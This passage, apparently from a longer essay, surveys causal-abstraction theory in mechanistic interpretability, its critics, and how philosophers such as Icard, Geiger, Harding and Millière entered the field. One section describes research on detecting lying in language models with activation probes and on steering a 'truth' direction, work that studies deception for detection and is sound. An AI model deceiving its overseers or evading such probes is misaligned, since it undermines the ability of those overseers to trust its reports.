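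Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem as a stronger version of the triviality argument, the objection to loose mappings that Putnam made in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. Chalmers's requirement that causal relations match does not stop this version, because the definition already includes that requirement.

Geiger, Harding and Icard still defend abstraction-under-translation as a minimal notion of implementation. Anyone with the right translation can control the network by intervening on the algorithm's variables, and can change one variable without disturbing the others. If the aim is to explain one fixed pattern of behavior in one system, they find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer. But they argue that a true claim of implementation may be a poor explanation.

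Their example is a circuit called M\*, which solves the same task as the circuit with two comparisons:

- D1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- D2 is the final answer, computed in one step from all four inputs.
- C copies D2.

D1 has no effect on the output. But if we define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal, M\* matches the original circuit. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, D1 is 0 and D2 is 1, so B1 and B2 are both 0, as in the original. To hold B1 at 1, we must set D1 to 1 and rewire D2 so that it depends only on whether A3 and A4 are equal. D2 and C then become 0, which is what the original circuit gives when B1 is held at 1. Under this translation, M\* implements an algorithm that compares the results of two comparisons, even though it computes only one of them separately and that result doesn't affect its output.

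Most people would object that M\* does not really work that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this intuition to our expectation that a good explanation should help us predict behavior on inputs we have not tried. Suppose a child uses the original circuit to solve the task with shapes and faces. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to solve a version with arrows in place of faces, because only the inputs to one comparison have changed. An explanation that depends on rewiring D2 gives us much less reason to expect this.

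They cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues as evidence that real models allow such predictions. The team located variables in language models using only linear translations, then used those variables to predict behavior on altered versions of a task, including versions that could defeat other methods of prediction. For example, an altered version of the price task from the Alpaca study could change the currency to Turkish lira but keep the same comparison of numbers.

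Another part of the reply is less convincing. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that Sutter and colleagues found the required translations very hard to identify, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of only one of the algorithms, which stores the identity of the first object and stayed near 50% with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small in that case, since the activations still seemed to contain the object's identity. The other algorithms for the task fitted almost perfectly, as did the one for Pythia, so the difficulty of learning a translation is not a reliable safeguard.

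The defence also narrows what can be claimed for the theory. The definition is exact once someone has chosen which translations to allow, but it does not determine which ones to allow or which algorithm will best predict what a network does next.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Limiting translations would not solve a puzzle from the online forum LessWrong, because the puzzle involves no translation. The post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no influence on the output. The proposed abstraction is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. In the puzzle, X1 and X2 are always equal, and Y1 is matched to the irrelevant input X2, Y2 to X3, and Y3 to X5.

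When both inputs are 0, holding Y2 at 1 gives the chain the values 0, 1, 1. Holding X3 at 1 in the original model leaves X2 at 0 and makes X5 equal to 1, so the values match. They also match in the other cases, so the chain counts as a valid abstraction even though it identifies the wrong input as the cause. The mistake shows only when the inputs differ. If X1 is 1 and X2 is 0, the chain predicts an output of 0, but the model gives 1.

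One commenter replied that an explanation can be useful on a narrow range of inputs as long as it states that range. Here, that means adding the condition that X1 equals X2. The post's author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation good. Even within that range, the output depends on X1 and not on X2.

The condition matters in practice because researchers often generate prompts from templates. If two features always occur together in a template, researchers using interchange interventions may attribute the model's behavior to the wrong one. Readers can better judge how far to trust the result if the range is stated, but researchers can only determine which feature the model uses by testing prompts in which one feature occurs without the other.

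### Activations outside the natural range

The state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run of the toy network, and the proof by Sutter and colleagues relies on similar states. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create such states. The three common methods it examines, including the version of DAS used on Alpaca, all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

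Simple geometry explains why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from its center. Grant and colleagues prove that the same can happen with almost any shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes.

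Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless for many purposes if the later layers respond as they otherwise would, for instance because the next weights cancel the difference. It can mislead when it activates a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. In one of the researchers' examples, a network answers "A" if any of three neurons is active. Inputs of class A activate the first or second neuron, and inputs of class B activate none. The researchers add the average difference between the two classes to the activations for a class B input. The answer changes to "A", as intended, but for one of the two B inputs this happens only through the third neuron, which no natural input activates. The experiment appears to confirm an account of how the network recognizes class A, even though the network never recognizes natural inputs that way.

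A change can also have no visible effect in one context and alter the answer in another. In an extended version of the example, the modified state gives "A" when a context variable is below 0.75 and a third answer, "C", when it is above 0.75. No natural state gives "C" when the variable is below 1. Researchers who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the problem, and they cannot test every context.

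As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS that pulls the modified activations towards the average of natural activations with the same values for the algorithm's variables. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the modified activations closer to the natural range without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, the penalty also improved transfer to classes of input that DAS had not seen. But a smaller departure from the natural range can still activate a hidden pathway, and the researchers have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

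The construction in the theorem puts the algorithm's answers in states that no ordinary run reaches. Allowing only states that some input produces would block this construction, but would also rule out many ordinary interchange interventions, as the example of the disc shows.

### Straight and curved representations

Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations. This assumes that a network stores each variable along its own set of directions (the linear representation hypothesis). Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that successfully use this assumption for arithmetic, sentiment, syntax and other tasks. They know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

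Smaller networks provide such a case. Csordás, Geiger and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If the same symbol appears in two positions, the networks store both occurrences along the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

It is less clear whether curved representations count as linear. Sutter and colleagues cite research that found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. They count the circle as evidence against linear representation, whereas Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it as a linear feature with several dimensions. A circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, and swapping both coordinates in that plane replaces one day with another. Swapping only one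 coordinate, or moving in a straight line between two days, takes the representation off the circle and can create the unnatural states that Grant and colleagues warn about.

Geiger, Harding and Icard expect researchers to have to deal with shapes more complex than flat subspaces. They cite two papers from 2026, one by Karkada and colleagues on how symmetries in language shape a model's representations, and one by Wurgaft, Geiger and colleagues on the geometry that representations share with behavior. If a network's variables follow curves that no flat subspace isolates, researchers who use only rotations will miss them, but those who allow unrestricted translations can find variables that the network does not use. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the right limit on translations may depend on the type of network and the task. Researchers would then need independent evidence of how a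 network stores information before deciding which translations to allow.

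## How philosophers and logicians have entered interpretability by this route

A philosophy professor, his doctoral student and a linguistics PhD with a master's degree in computer science suggest that the right translations may depend on the network. The professor, Thomas Icard, began in mathematical logic. His Stanford profile lists papers from 2011 and 2012 on provability logic, which studies what formal theories can prove about provability. His later papers cover language, probability and how people judge causes. In 2025–26 he taught mathematical logic, metalogic (the study of what logical systems can and cannot do) and a new course on mechanistic interpretability.

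### From the logic of programs to neural networks

With Duligur Ibeling, Icard worked out how to treat a computer program as a causal model. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, interpret a sentence such as "if X were 1, Y would be 2" as a claim about a program. To check the claim, we run the program with X fixed at 1, so that the program can't overwrite it, and see whether Y comes out as 2. They also ask which rules of reasoning hold for such sentences.

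Programs in general obey few of the rules that hold for ordinary causal models. In an ordinary causal model, holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, but in a program it can change the result. Suppose a program writes 1 in a memory cell, uses that 1 in a calculation and then resets the cell to 0. Holding the cell at 0 throughout gives it the same final value but changes the calculation. The follow-up paper, *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019), therefore covers only programs whose variables have a causal order.

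Geiger and colleagues rely on this work when they treat algorithms as causal models. In a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, each cell of the tape becomes a variable, and an intervention fixes the cell's contents. Ibeling is also second author on *Causal Abstraction*, whose rules for interventionals take the same logical approach.

Atticus Geiger started working with Icard as an undergraduate. He earned a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science at Stanford, both in 2019, and a PhD in linguistics there in 2023. In his undergraduate thesis, which Icard and the linguist Christopher Potts advised, he studied whether neural networks can learn natural logic, a logic that works directly on ordinary sentences. The BERT experiment on negation belongs to the same line of research.

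The theory and the experiments developed together. In spring 2020, Geiger gave a guest lecture on causal abstraction in Stanford's graduate logic seminar. Later that year he published his first study with interchange interventions, written with Kyle Richardson and Potts, on word meaning and negation in BERT. In a 2021 paper, he, Icard, Potts and Hanson Lu explicitly based the method on causal abstraction. In October 2023, Geiger used a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to start Pr(Ai)²R, a remote non-profit research group that offered internships to students in other countries. He later joined Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research.

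### Representation and variable binding

Jacqueline Harding studied philosophy at Cambridge and logic in Amsterdam before starting a PhD at Stanford, where Icard advised her dissertation. She had already co-written an experimental paper in 2018 on how language models track grammatical agreement.

Researchers often explain a model's behavior by what it "represents", and Harding wanted a way to test such explanations. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding uses three criteria that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept:

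- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property, here the word's part of speech.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A probe can test whether a model's activations carry a piece of information. To test whether the model uses that information, Harding defines an intervention that removes it and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. Other interventions change which label the later layers read from the activations. If BERT did represent "waltzes" as a verb, correcting the label should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

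*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticizes these criteria for tying representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting explanations less general. It also rejects the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. The first criticism also applies to interchange interventions, because high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on one task does not show that a model uses the same variable in another.

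Raphaël Millière's degrees are all in philosophy, according to his Schmidt Sciences profile, and he has taught at Oxford since 2025. Schmidt Sciences funds his project on "interpretability illusions". He has also explained interpretability methods to other philosophers. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare a probe to a device that reads the ripples after someone throws block letters into a pond. The device might recover the word they spelled, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents it.

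Millière's experimental work with Geiger addresses an old dispute about whether neural networks can handle variables. A conventional computer can store any value under a name and look it up later. Critics of neural networks argued that systematic thought needs this ability, and that a network could have it only by imitating a conventional computer. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j" among irrelevant ones, and the network had to give the value of w.

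The network's accuracy was about 12% at first, then jumped to 56% when the network learned to give the number on the first or second line, which often worked because long chains tended to start there. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99.9%. To see how the finished network found the answer, the researchers ran interchange interventions with source programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. In most programs, the number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next. But when the answer was on the first line, the network usually sent it straight to the end of the program, so it was still using the early shortcut.

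Wu and colleagues show that a network can learn to track variables without any built-in memory for them. This does not settle the dispute, because some critics had already accepted that a network could do this and would say that such a network merely implements a conventional computer.

### How one paper grew

*Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical paper, changed considerably through contact with experiments. The January 2023 draft, titled *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023), had three authors, two from Stanford's linguistics department and one from philosophy. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a 64-page version with eleven authors in May 2025.

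The draft matched each high-level variable to its own group of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), also from 2023, looks for variables that share neurons. In the published version, Geiger and colleagues call the restriction to separate groups a shortcoming of existing theory and add interventionals to remove it. They also cite sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that share neurons, with only a few features active at a time.

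The intended audience also changed from researchers in explainable AI, a broad field that includes methods for explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone, to researchers in mechanistic interpretability. The draft restated five methods in terms of causal abstraction. The final version restates ten, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction to change its behavior. The draft listed causal models with loops first among its contributions, but the final version uses them mainly in a worked example about a sorting algorithm. Both versions include the proof that abstraction breaks down into three operations and the hope of holding claims about networks to "the highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation".

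Four of the eight new authors, Zhengxuan Wu, Jing Huang, Aryaman Arora and Noah Goodman, had also worked on the reply to Makelov and colleagues. The theory now had several authors who also ran experiments, though the author list doesn't show who contributed what.

Training in philosophy and logic helped the group write exact definitions and construct counterexamples such as the circuit M\*. It also helped them recognize Putnam's old objection in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues. But to locate a variable in Alpaca, Geiger, Wu, Potts and Goodman needed programming skills and experience with neural networks.

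### The argument that interpretability needs philosophy

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should work with philosophers throughout their research instead of consulting them afterwards. Its nine authors, who work in philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen, discuss three open problems: how to divide a network into parts, what a "feature" is, and how to detect deception from a model's internals.

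Deception is the best example in support of their view. On the standard philosophical definitions, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and to lie is to state something one doesn't believe. A lie detector for language models therefore has to find something like a belief inside the model. In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations.

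The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested these probes and found that they often relied on features that correlated with truth in the training data but not in general. They also argued that information in a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it, a condition much like Harding's second criterion. Partly in response, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new datasets and changed the models' activations directly. Moving the activations along the direction that the probes had found made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

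Williams and colleagues answer the objection that interpretability researchers could do this thinking themselves. They say it takes philosophical training and knowledge of the literature, and that people who don't have to build the systems find it easier to question basic assumptions. Levinstein and Herrmann's work only partly supports this reply. They did bring a better concept of belief, but they also ran the probes, and the failures they found were a problem on any definition of belief. Williams and colleagues don't compare projects with and without philosophers, so their examples show that philosophy can help but not how often it does.

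### How a newcomer can start

Stanford first offered its course on mechanistic interpretability, CS 221M, in spring 2026 and received more than 200 applications. Icard and Geiger taught it with Amir Zur and Jing Huang. The first five weeks covered probes, steering, causal abstraction, the design of inputs for interchange interventions, and DAS. Most of these classes used interactive notebooks that combined explanations with runnable code. Guest lecturers from universities and companies taught most of the remaining weeks.

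The course website and syllabus list no formal prerequisites, and the second class reviewed how language models work, but students still had to write code for the final project. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* bases 75% of the grade on that project and the rest on participation. Students chose a paper from the past five years, re-implemented one key experiment and explained it so that a classmate could follow.

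Stanford's *CS 221M Final Project Description* recommends groups of two or three, each with a PhD student or industry researcher as a mentor. By the seventh week, students need code that reproduces one figure. One example project is a walk-through of Marks and Tegmark's work on truth. Philosophers could try a project like this on their own, because a beginner can check the code against the published result.

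Stanford generally did not allow auditing and did not record the first half of the course, but the course website lists slides and notebooks for most of those classes. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* includes a recording of Geiger's fall 2025 lecture in another Stanford course. He starts with steering, reaches interchange interventions after 26 minutes and DAS after 41, and ends with the lookback study.

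Other universities also offer routes into interpretability. The University of Amsterdam ran a four-week project in 2025–26, *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, for students in its logic master's program, which Harding also attended. The project required only some Python. A spring 2026 course at Northeastern University put PhD students from other fields in teams with computer scientists to write publishable papers. The course required linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python and PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. Nanda and Smith write in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* that most people greatly overestimate the skills they need to begin.

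### How far others can copy these careers

Four successful careers are weak evidence of the odds of success, since people who tried this route and gave up are much harder to find. Geiger also had substantial technical training before he started his PhD, including a master's degree in computer science and a software engineering internship. Harding had published an experiment before she came to Stanford. Millière is the best example of someone who came from philosophy alone, but he ran his variable-binding study with Geiger and a member of Geiger's group.

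Much also depended on outside grants and on Stanford, where Icard, Geiger, Harding and Potts could work together for years. A philosopher elsewhere may find it easier to do as Millière did and bring a well-defined question to people who already run experiments.

Most philosophers who work on AI outside universities seem to do other things. Daily Nous, in *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), names Amanda Askell and Levinstein at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, among others. It gives few details of their work, though Harvey Lederman said he was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". In the comments, Samuel Elgin describes consulting work in which he gives AI systems moral dilemmas and assesses their arguments, without any programming. Tim O'Keefe recalls a year at Cycorp, a company that hired philosophers to write common-sense knowledge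 in formal logic. But another commenter, finishing a PhD in AI ethics and governance, found that most jobs at AI firms required programming skills the degree had not taught.
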